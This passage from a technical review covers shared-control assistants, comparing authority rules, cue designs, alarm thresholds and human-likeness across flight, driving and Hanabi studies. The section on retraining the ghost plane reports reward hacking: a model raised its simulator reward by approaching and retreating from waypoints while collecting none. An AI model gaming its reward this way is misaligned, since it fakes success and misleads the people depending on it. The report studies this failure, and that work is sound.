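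One common rule gives the assistant more control as it becomes more confident about what the person wants. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses this rule but limits the assistant's share of control, *α*, to 0.8 so that the person always has some influence. At that limit, the person still can't override the assistant. If the assistant pushes fully right and the person fully left, the output is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 to the right.

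*BlenDAgger* instead returns control to the person when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. The software measures how far the current situation is from the tenth most similar one in its training data, and treats a large distance as a sign of uncertainty. It also smooths changes in *α* over time so that the person can adjust to them.

*BlenDAgger* also gives people more control when they push hard or disagree with the robot, so it suits people who know what they are doing. But it would give more control to a disoriented pilot who pushes hard the wrong way. For such a pilot, a safer rule might be to hand over control in a disagreement only when the assistant is also uncertain.

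Authority can also depend on trust, as it does for Li and Zhang's rescue robots. Li and Zhang argue that the simplest rule, which makes a robot's chance of overruling an instruction proportional to the person's estimated trust, can limit the team's performance because it only follows trust. In their user study, robots that also tried to build and repair trust improved both the team's performance and people's acceptance of them, compared with a method that ignored trust. But the participants typed their commands, and nobody knows whether software can estimate trust quickly enough to set *α* in an unstable vehicle.

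Kille and colleagues varied the wheelchair's help by location. Each participant first pushed the chair from a doorway to an opening across the room 15 times without help, and the software calculated their average path. It then steered them towards that path in two ways. One gave full help throughout, while the other reduced it to nothing halfway and gave full help only at the start and end, where accuracy mattered.

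Accuracy at the important points was comparable, but people felt significantly more in control when the help faded in the middle, even though the constant help guided them along their own usual path. An assistant that closely follows a person's habits can apparently still feel restrictive if it corrects every small departure from them.

The fading help was also weaker overall, so people may have just preferred less help. Kille and colleagues could test this by adding a third version that spreads the same total help evenly along the path. If people still felt more in control with the fading version, its timing would be the likelier explanation.

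### An arrow or a plane to imitate

An assistant with no authority over the controls can still present its advice in different ways. Mannan compared two of them in a flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to steer a plane through floating spheres in a set order. The plane flew at a fixed speed, so they controlled only its pitch and roll. They flew for five minutes, starting a new run whenever they had collected every sphere or crashed.

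One cue was a three-dimensional arrow pointing to the next waypoint. The other was a "ghost plane", a second plane on the screen that showed how an AI trained to fly by reinforcement learning would pitch and roll to get there.

Twenty-six people completed two sessions, 7 to 10 days apart. In the first, they flew alone and then with each cue. Between sessions, Mannan retrained the AI on their flights. In the second, they flew alone again, then with the retrained ghost always visible and with it visible only when the software estimated that they needed help. Mannan counterbalanced the order of the two assisted flights in each session.

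After each assisted flight, people rated their trust in the AI on the seven-point scale from the balancing experiment. They also rated the AI's effect on their performance, with 4 meaning no effect.

| Cue | Trust | Perceived effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 5.50 | 5.69 |
| Original ghost, always visible | 3.73 | 4.04 |
| Retrained ghost, always visible | 3.38 | 4.00 |
| Retrained ghost, visible only when needed | 4.00 | 4.65 |

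The dissertation's discussion gives 5.69 and 4.04 as trust scores, but in its results table they are ratings of the effect on performance. The arrow's correct trust score is still almost 1.8 points higher than the original ghost's (*p* < 0.001).

The arrow also helped more with the main task, collecting waypoints. People collected significantly more with the arrow than when flying alone, but not with the ghost. The ghost reduced the most violent manoeuvres, as measured by peak g-force, but people spent more time upside down with it. With either cue, people wandered less between waypoints and spent more time with the joystick close to its limits. Neither cue significantly changed the number of crashes or completed runs.

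Compared with flying alone, the arrow also lowered average ratings of mental demand from 5.04 to 4.42 and of frustration from 4.77 to 4.04. The ghost raised average ratings of physical demand from 3.23 to 3.92, and many participants said it was hard to keep lining themselves up with it.

Some of the improvement over solo flight may come from practice, because everyone flew alone first. Participants' average rating of their own performance rose from 2.19 alone to 3.58 with the arrow, but was still 3.23 when they flew alone again about a week later. Practice is less of a problem for the comparison between the arrow and the ghost, because their order varied.

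That comparison also can't show whether people trusted the arrow because it was simple or because it was always right. The arrow pointed straight at the waypoint, using only geometry, while the ghost copied a trained AI that could choose poorly. To separate these explanations, Mannan could show the AI's recommended pitch and roll as a pair of arrows. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) avoids this kind of problem. Its 25 participants shared control of a robot arm with visual or audio feedback, each in a simple and a detailed version, so the researchers can separate the effect of the medium from that of the amount of detail.

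### Who benefited from the ghost

Mannan used the first solo flight to sort people into 10 novices, 12 intermediates and 4 experts. Intermediates gained most from the ghost. They collected more waypoints, flew less violently and overcorrected less. Experts collected fewer waypoints and spent more time upside down, although they trusted the assistance more than the other groups did and believed it had improved their flying.

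The experts' decline may be partly a statistical artefact. Mannan used the same solo flight to choose the groups and to measure how much each group changed. Anyone who flew unusually well that day was more likely to count as an expert and to do worse next time, with or without a ghost. A second solo flight before the assisted ones would fix this, since one flight could define the groups and the other could serve as the baseline. The comparison would still be uncertain with only four experts.

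If expert pilots overrate a cue that harms them, letting them choose their own level of help will not protect them. Mannan suggests that the assistant should instead estimate a pilot's skill and adjust its help accordingly.

### Retraining the ghost

Mannan retrained the AI on recorded human flights with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind SAC-AIRL in the balancing experiment. One version learned from every assisted flight, including the crashes. It earned an average reward of 309.8 in the simulator, compared with 281.7 for the original AI. But in a five-minute test it collected no waypoints, while the original collected 30.

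The simulator's reward explains how this could happen. At each moment, part of it was

max(3 × progress, 0) + 1 / distance,

where progress is movement towards the next waypoint. Moving closer earns points, but moving away costs nothing, so a plane can approach a waypoint, retreat and collect the same points again. It also earns points just for staying nearby. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which an AI scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Had Mannan chosen the version with the highest reward, as in the pendulum study, participants would have had to follow a ghost that never reached its target.

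The version Mannan chose had learned only from successful flights with the arrow or ghost. It collected 28 waypoints in the same test and completed the course seven times, as often as the original. But it flew slightly less like a skilled human pilot, scoring 11.56 to the original's 10.62 on a measure of distance from expert flying, where lower is closer. The most human-like version scored 10.24 but completed the course only twice.

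Average trust fell from 3.73 to 3.38 after retraining. Mannan suggests this was because the AI flew in a less human-like way, but the evidence is weak. The fall in trust was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.195), and the change in human-likeness was small compared with the spread among the retrained versions, which scored between 10.24 and 18.79. The two ratings also came from sessions at least a week apart. Since retraining failed to make the AI more human-like, the study could not test whether a more human-like AI would be trusted more.

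### Vibration and sound

Vibration can cue a pilot without relying on sight or language. Visual cues may be a poor choice when a pilot's eyes are already giving them false information. Mannan notes that people generally react faster to sound but may not understand spoken instructions quickly enough in an emergency.

Researchers have tested vibration with 30 blindfolded people in the physical balancing machine on which the pendulum task is based. Twenty of them wore four small vibrating devices on each arm. When the machine tilted more than 1° to one side, the device nearest that shoulder vibrated, and the other three on that arm were added in order down the arm at 7°, 15° and 31°. The vibration indicated how far people had tilted, and they had to work out the correction themselves.

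On the first day, participants balanced upright and could feel which way was down. On the second day, the machine turned in a horizontal plane, and they became disoriented. At first, the group without vibration lost control 2.5 times as often as people who had vibration but no special training with it. All the groups still balanced worse than on the first day, and 90% of those with vibration said it conflicted with their own sense of where they were.

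People who had vibration without special training improved little over the second day, but a lack of trust was not the obstacle. They rated their trust in the vibration at 84% on average, and their trust did not change significantly when they became disoriented. They also knew that their senses were misleading them.

On the first day, the researchers moved the third group's balance point away from upright without saying where it was, so people had to use the vibration to find it. The next day, this group felt the same conflict but balanced better and kept improving. For a disoriented pilot, practice that makes a cue necessary may be more useful than persuading the pilot to trust it. When the researchers switched the vibration off at the end, neither group that had used it did worse than people who had never had it, so there was no sign of harmful dependence.

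### Help only when needed

In Mannan's second session, the ghost that was visible only when needed appeared if a crash predictor estimated at least a 30% chance of a crash within the next half-second, or if the next waypoint had been out of the pilot's view for more than 30 seconds.

Trust was higher when the ghost appeared only occasionally than when it was always visible (4.00 against 3.38, *p* = 0.005), and about 84% of participants preferred the occasional ghost. If people had no real preference, a majority that large among 26 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Because the order varied, this result is much better evidence than the preference for retrained assistants in the pendulum study. Participants called the constant ghost distracting, disorienting and mentally exhausting, and said that occasional help left them with more control.

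However, neither crashes nor waypoints differed significantly between the two versions. Mannan had predicted fewer crashes, but a warning half a second before a crash leaves someone who takes 0.4 seconds to react only a tenth of a second to turn the plane. The reminder about lost waypoints was probably the more useful of the two triggers.

Changing when the ghost appeared raised trust more than retraining it had, but people still trusted it much less than they had trusted the arrow. It is unclear whether they liked the timing or just saw less of a cue they disliked. A tester could find out by showing some people the ghost at random moments for the same total time. If trust rose just as much, the increase would be due to seeing the ghost less rather than to the trigger rule.

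### Where to set the alarm

An assistant that acts only when needed depends on a detector, and when crashes are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector seems accurate. The share of alarms that are right is

(*d* × *h*) / (*d* × *h* + (1 − *d*) × *f*),

where *d* is the share of moments that precede a crash, *h* is the detector's hit rate and *f* is its false-alarm rate. The table applies this to three settings of an imaginary detector.

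| Setting | Hits | False alarms | Alarms that are right, if 1% of moments are dangerous | If 20% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 98% | 15% | 6% | 62% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 15% | 82% |
| Strict | 70% | 1% | 41% | 95% |

A stricter setting makes alarms more credible but misses more crashes. Based on the last column, it seems better to run the detector only when the vehicle is already in a risky state. The pendulum assistant did this by ignoring its crash predictor at tilts below 12°.

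The right threshold also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a missed warning costs *M* and a false one costs *F*. If the predicted probability of a crash is *p*, staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and giving a warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The assistant should give a warning when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Mannan's threshold of 0.3 in the flight simulator makes sense if a missed warning is about 2.3 times as bad as a false one. The threshold of 0.8 in the pendulum task implies that a false warning is four times as bad as a missed one. That seems reasonable because the arrow appeared anyway once the tilt passed 15°, so a missed warning did little harm. It would be a strange judgement if the predictor were the pilot's only protection.

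This reasoning works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that crashes follow about 30% of the moments the predictor rates at 30%. Mannan chose 0.3 by comparing how many crashes different thresholds would catch and how many false alarms they would cause, which is sensible when nobody has checked the probabilities.

The threshold also depends on how much authority the assistant has. A pilot can ignore a false arrow, but a false override pushes the vehicle the wrong way, so *F* is much larger. A designer could start with vibration when the risk is low, add an arrow as the risk rises, and briefly take control only when a crash is very likely and the pilot has no time to react. This would give the pilot some notice before any override. None of the studies described here has tested such a sequence.

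### Does an assistant that does less earn less trust?

*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent trade-off between workload and trust. Nineteen people did four jobs at once on a screen: tracking a moving target with a joystick, watching gauges, managing fuel levels and answering radio calls. An assistant could take over one job at a time, so the division of control kept changing.

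All participants worked with a rule-based assistant in one session of about 50 minutes. In the other, about half worked with a reinforcement-learning assistant and the rest with a version that kept learning during the session. They rated trust and workload every 7.5 minutes and filled in longer questionnaires at the end.

| | Rule-based | Reinforcement learning | Kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
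| Workload during the session (1 to 5) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| Workload afterwards (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Trust during the session (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| "I trust the AI", afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.40 |
| "The AI works reliably", afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.90 |

People's workload was lowest with the ordinary reinforcement-learning assistant at both times. In the final questionnaire, they also rated it lowest for trust and reliability. Singh and colleagues suggest that it intervened less, which spared people effort but gave them less support.

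Their records don't clearly support this. That assistant took over the gauges least often, but it took over the radio more often than either of the others, and the tracking task far more often than the rule-based one. The final ratings on "I trust the AI" also differ by less than a tenth of a point, which means little with 19 people.

The same assistant had the highest trust ratings during the sessions. The timing of the final questionnaire may explain the reversal. Every session ended with a period of overload, when trust in all three assistants was lower, and people filled in the questionnaire straight afterwards. They may have been judging the last few minutes more than the whole session.

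To find out whether helping less often reduces trust, a tester would need to set the number of interventions directly, for example by having one assistant act at every opportunity and an otherwise identical one act at every second opportunity. The tester should also vary the difficulty of the final period between participants, so that a hard finish does not lower everyone's last rating.

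## Deciding how closely the assistant should behave like a person

An assistant can resemble a person in at least four ways:

- *Looks or voice.* It has a face or a name, or it speaks.
- *How people in general act.* It controls the task as people usually do, like an assistant trained on recordings of many pilots.
- *How this user acts.* It does what its own user would do, like a car that replays its owner's steering.
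- *This user's goals.* It pursues what the user cares about, such as comfort over speed, perhaps by means the user would not have chosen.

An assistant can resemble a person in one way but not in others. It can have a cartoon face and still steer unlike any human, and an assistant that shares a pilot's goal of staying upright should not copy a push that would cause a crash. The claim that people trust human-like assistants is therefore hard to judge without knowing which kind of likeness is meant.

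### Measuring how similar the behaviour is

One way to measure how closely an assistant behaves like a person is to give it recorded situations and compare its actions with what the person did. The root mean square of the differences is its prediction error. Mannan and colleagues calculated this using recordings from the physical balancing machine, on a scale where a full push of the joystick is 1. One LSTM, trained on human data, had an error of 0.013, while DDPG, a reinforcement-learning assistant, had an error of 0.803.

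That comparison favors the LSTM because it takes the person's own joystick movements over the last 0.2 seconds as input, while DDPG gets only tilt and speed. The machine's recordings have 50 samples a second, and a hand barely moves between samples. A rule that predicts the joystick will stay where it is might do nearly as well as the LSTM, so a tester should report that rule's error too.

Another measure is the rate of disagreement, the share of moments at which the person and the assistant push in opposite directions. It is closer to what the person feels, but it doesn't account for how hard each one pushes. If the person pushes at +0.1 and the assistant at +1, they count as agreeing, though the person would probably find the assistant far too forceful.

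The third measure, the distance between two distributions, compares how often each kind of action occurs. A common version, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average change that would turn one set of values into the other. For two lists of equal length, the tester sorts both and averages the differences between matching entries.

Sorting discards the order of the actions, which can hide a complete contradiction. Suppose the assistant makes a person's four pushes in reverse order:

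| Moment | Person | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

The lists are identical once sorted, so the distance between them is zero. But the two push in opposite directions at every moment, and the prediction error is about 0.89.

In the flight study, Mannan used the Wasserstein distance to score how closely the AI's flying resembled a person's. The score compares summary figures for whole flights, such as time spent upside down, so it doesn't show whether the AI and a person would do the same thing at the same moment. It also compares the AI with the four participants classed as experts. The other 22 people who used the ghost plane flew differently, so a good score would not show that the AI flew like them.

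The disagreement rate is the most useful of the three measures for joint control, preferably with a separate figure for how hard the person and the assistant push against each other. Distributions are better for describing general style, such as whether an assistant makes short taps or long pushes.

### Why similarity might help or harm

If an assistant acts the way its user would, the user can predict it by asking what they would do next. The two should also conflict less, which matters most when the system blends their commands. If the assistant's movements follow a familiar pattern, the user can tell early what each one is for, which roboticists call legible intent.

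An assistant that copies people also copies their errors. It may add no skill that the user lacks, and the user may trust it no more than they trust themselves. Lee and See reported that people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed as well as they did.

There is a mathematical limit to how far a useful assistant can avoid conflict. Suppose that at each moment the only choices are left and right, and one of them is correct. When the person and the assistant agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their accuracy has to come from moments when they disagree. Therefore

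disagreement rate ≥ assistant's accuracy − person's accuracy.

If a disoriented pilot is right 70% of the time and the assistant 95%, they must disagree at least 25% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree 32% of the time (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95). An assistant that copied this pilot perfectly would never disagree, but it would also be wrong 30% of the time.

A low disagreement rate is a poor goal by itself. Developers should try to remove disagreements in which the person is right or either direction would work, and keep those in which the assistant prevents a mistake.

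### Cars that drive like their owners

Research on automated cars has tested similarity to the user most directly. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive through traffic situations in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same situations in cars with four driving styles: defensive, aggressive, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell the students that one style was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

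Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own in at least one of the four tests. The other six never did, so copying the user's style would have suited them. On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (*p* = 0.012), though the difference was clear in only two of the tests.

People were also poor at recognising their own driving. Across the tests, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. During a replay of their own driving, one student said the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have".

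People may like driving that feels like theirs, or they may assume that driving they like resembles their own. The same doubt applies to Mayer and colleagues' finding that people chose agents whose playing style they considered similar to their own. If a developer asks users whether an assistant acts as they do, their answers may reflect how much they like the assistant more than how similar it is to them.

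In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) asked participants about trust, which Basu and colleagues did not do. The 32 participants rode in a simulator that moves with the simulated car, along a winding rural road in clear weather and in rain. The car controlled its own speed throughout, so the replay of each participant's driving reproduced only their steering.

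| Steering style | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Judges situations well (1 to 5) | Predictable (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 3.95 | 4.19 | 8.44 |
| Centre of the lane | 3.89 | 3.94 | 7.87 |
| Replay of the participant | 3.55 | 3.75 | 7.63 |
| Sporty | 3.04 | 3.25 | 6.64 |

People trusted the replay of their own steering significantly less than the passive style (*p* = 0.009) and found it less predictable (*p* = 0.011). This is evidence against the main argument for copying the user, which is that people should find their own steering the easiest to predict. Participants also rated the developers' concern for their wellbeing lower after the replay (3.61 out of 5) than after the passive ride (4.16).

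Copied errors may be part of the reason. Half the participants had never used a driving simulator, and the replay in clear weather came from their first drive on the route. People were slightly more relaxed during the replay of their drive in the rain, though this could have been chance. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people drive more carefully in rain, but the participants also had more practice by then.

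The passive car's advantage may have come from clear reactions. When a truck approached, the car started moving away 80 metres ahead. Trucks made people less relaxed with every other driving style but made almost no difference with this one. Only 15% of participants said they clearly noticed differences in how the cars reacted to oncoming traffic, so an early reaction may reassure people without their noticing it. The passive car also cornered more gently, which could explain some of its popularity.

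The settings for the passive style came from the cautious end of the range recorded in real drivers. The style's success therefore supports copying careful people in general, even if copying the user is a mistake.

Earlier studies disagree about whether people want a car to drive as they do. Haselberger and colleagues cite four in which people preferred their own driving style, two that found the opposite (one by Basu and colleagues) and two in which the preference depended on age. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) still expect users to want a car that drives much as they do. Their software represents driving style as a single number, which it can learn from the user's preferences and which the user can change to make the car more or less aggressive.

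*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) instead proposes adjusting the car's speed at places where the driver has intervened. It also criticises earlier work for checking how well a car mimicked its driver without asking drivers whether they liked the result. Interventions are better evidence of how someone wants to be driven than demonstrations are, but they reveal only complaints strong enough to make the driver act.

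All the participants in the tests by Basu and colleagues and by Haselberger and colleagues judged the cars as passengers. They weren't holding the controls, so they couldn't feel a disagreement over steering in their hands, as someone sharing control would. These studies therefore could not detect whether similarity to a person's own driving raises trust by reducing such conflict, and they don't rule out a benefit in joint control.

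### Partners in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, partners have no face or voice and can communicate only through their moves and a few permitted hints, so people judge them almost entirely on how they play. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with a rule-based agent and one trained by reinforcement learning, without telling them which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, but people viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found it unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

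People evidently don't dislike learned agents as such. In the larger 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, which tested eight types of agent, some of the highest teamwork ratings went to learned agents trained by off-belief learning, which discourages private conventions. The two agents from the 2021 study received comparable ratings this time. These results make it less clear that people preferred the rule-based agent in 2021 because it played like a human, using conventions common among human players.

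Neither study tested human-likeness directly. The 2025 study left out agents trained to imitate people because their developers had not released the models. It provides better evidence about moves that look like mistakes. Participants could press a button whenever they found a partner's move questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the agent played a card it had enough information to identify as unplayable.

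Agents that more often discarded a card they knew to be playable also had lower ratings. Siu and colleagues estimate that ratings fell by 9 points out of 35 for each additional percentage point of moves that were such discards. However, every agent except one that moved at random made this mistake in at most 0.5% of its moves, so the largest difference among the others corresponds to about 4.5 points. The correlation was also weak (−0.20), and with so few types of agent, some other difference between them could explain it.

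Some good moves look like mistakes at first. Siu and colleagues cite "Move 37" in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which observers thought was an error until they understood that it was decisive. They suggest training an AI to avoid such moves or explaining them to the person beforehand. In an unstable vehicle, the nearest equivalent is an anticipatory push in the direction the vehicle is leaning, which slows its swing back. Training the assistant to avoid these pushes would make it balance worse, so it is better to explain them before the first trial.

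Hanabi also gives players time to examine every move. People at a joystick may miss an odd correction, or notice it only as an unexpected movement of the vehicle, so strange-looking actions could affect trust less or more than they do in the card game.

### Human-like looks and shared goals

A human-like appearance can affect trust even when it doesn't change the quality of the advice. In *Almost Human*, De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an animated character or a person, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like. When the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person might, these differences largely disappeared.

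Trust that survives occasional errors is useful if the assistant is usually right, but it is miscalibrated if the assistant's advice is getting steadily worse. A friendly face on the cockpit display could make a pilot slower to notice that the arrows have become unreliable. A developer who adds a face should therefore check whether people still reject wrong suggestions as often as they did without it.

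Trust has been linked more consistently to whether an assistant shares the user's goals. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), 89 people worked with five agents whose values matched theirs to different degrees. The agents suggested what to do in an imaginary hostage rescue. People gave higher trust ratings to agents they rated as sharing their values. Because the same people gave both ratings, some may have assumed that an agent they trusted shared their values.

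Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, changed the agent's priorities while people worked with it. Twelve engineering students searched a simulated town for threats. At each site, an agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot, which prevented injury but took time. The value of each choice was

−(weight on health × health lost) − (weight on time × time lost),

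where the two weights add up to 1.

Two people can sensibly make different choices because they weigh health and time differently. Suppose a site has a 20% chance of a threat, an injured person loses 10 units of health, and sending the robot takes 1 unit of time. For someone who puts a weight of 0.5 on health and 0.5 on time, going in without the robot has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 × 10, or 1.0, while sending it has a loss of 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. For someone who puts 0.3 on health and 0.7 on time, the losses are 0.6 and 0.7, so going in without the robot makes sense.

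Each student completed three missions of 40 sites, with a different version of the agent each time and the order varied between students:

- One assumed that the student had the same weights as the agent.
- Another estimated the student's weights from their choices and used them to predict the student's behaviour, but still made recommendations based on its own weights.
- The third also made its recommendations based on the student's estimated weights.

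Students trusted the third version most. On Muir's trust questionnaire, it scored significantly higher than the first (*p* = 0.001) and the second (*p* = 0.014). Students also agreed with significantly more of its recommendations. The single trust rating at the end of each mission showed a similar pattern, although the difference from the second version was not quite significant (*p* = 0.057).

The third version tried to recommend what the student would have wanted, so agreement was likely to rise. The study therefore can't show whether students trusted the agent because it shared their priorities or just because it agreed with them. The agent had some information about threats that the students lacked, so it could share their priorities and still disagree with them. Bhat and colleagues could separate the two explanations by comparing trust after those disagreements with trust after disagreements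 caused by different priorities.

This agent also gave only advice, and each student had time to consider it. In the balancing task, the pilot and the assistant usually already share the goal of staying upright. They are more likely to differ over secondary goals, such as whether to hold the vehicle still or save effort by letting it rock gently.

### What the pendulum and flight studies add

In the pendulum experiment, the imitation-trained assistants received higher average trust ratings, as Mannan and colleagues had expected. But the assistants also differed in skill, and probably in how long their arrows pointed the same way. Even if human-likeness had no effect on trust, people might have trusted a more skilled assistant less because its arrows were harder to interpret.

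Comparing assistants before and after retraining doesn't isolate the effect of similarity either, because retraining was meant to make them act more like people but also changed how well they balanced. Mannan and colleagues also counted disagreements only in the first session, before retraining, so they can't show how much closer each retrained version came to what participants would have done.

In the flight study, Mannan predicted that retraining would make the AI more human-like and that people would therefore trust it more. Instead, human-likeness and trust both fell slightly, and Mannan attributed the drop in trust to the drop in human-likeness. Mannan proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it rests on two versions of one AI. The data would look the same if human-likeness and trust had both fallen by coincidence.

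Mannan also notes that intermediate pilots' average trust fell from about 4.0 to 3.2. But the likeness score compares the AI with experts, so it is unclear why a slightly lower score would matter most to pilots who didn't fly like experts.

Likeness also seems to have mattered less than how the assistant presented its help. Trust rose when the same ghost plane appeared only when needed, and the arrow, which didn't imitate anyone, was trusted most.

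### When to match, exceed or complement the user

The safest way to make an assistant resemble its user is to have it pursue the user's goals, at least when those goals don't endanger anyone else. Developers should learn these goals by asking the user or by noting when the user intervenes. The way the user performs the task is weaker evidence, since many of Basu and colleagues' participants did not want to be driven the way they drove themselves.

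Matching the user's actions makes sense when several actions work equally well, the user can see what is happening, and the user and assistant act on the same control. A conflict would then annoy the user without improving the result. For example, if three light taps and one longer push both return the vehicle to balance, the assistant might as well use whichever the pilot prefers.

When the person is disoriented or much less skilled, the assistant should aim to do better than they would, provided there is an independent way to tell which action is right. It will often have to disagree with them, so its actions should be easy to interpret. Haselberger and colleagues' passive car is a good model because it reacted early and gently. Recordings of skilled people may be a useful starting point, but a developer should first remove the moments when those people pushed the wrong way.

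Complementing the user is best when each party has different controls or information. If the person steers and the assistant handles the throttle, copying the person's movements would make no sense. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) trains a Hanabi agent with a model of one person's decisions so that it learns to fit their habits. The agent averaged 16.5 points in games with other people, above the previous best for a person playing with an AI. This suggests that a partner that learns from one person can still suit others, although the score does not show whether people trusted it.

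How closely the assistant should imitate the pilot can change within a few seconds. Near the balance point, many pushes are safe, so the assistant can follow the pilot's style. At 45° there may be only one safe direction. When commands are blended, a developer could handle both cases by having the assistant choose the safe push closest to what this pilot would do.

Suppose any push between +0.3 and +0.9 is safe. If the pilot would push at +0.5, the assistant does the same. If the pilot would push at +0.2, the assistant pushes at +0.3, a difference the pilot might not notice. If the pilot would push at −0.6, the assistant still pushes at +0.3, even though this opposes the pilot. The assistant would also need enough authority to keep the blended command within the safe range.

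None of the studies above tests this rule. The rule depends on accurate predictions of both the vehicle and the pilot. Errors about the vehicle are more dangerous, because an assistant that misjudges which pushes are safe could help cause a crash, while one that misjudges the pilot's style may make a correction that feels unfamiliar. The rule is less useful with an arrow display, because the pilot sees only a direction. The developer can make the assistant more like the pilot only by changing which way the arrow points and when it appears.
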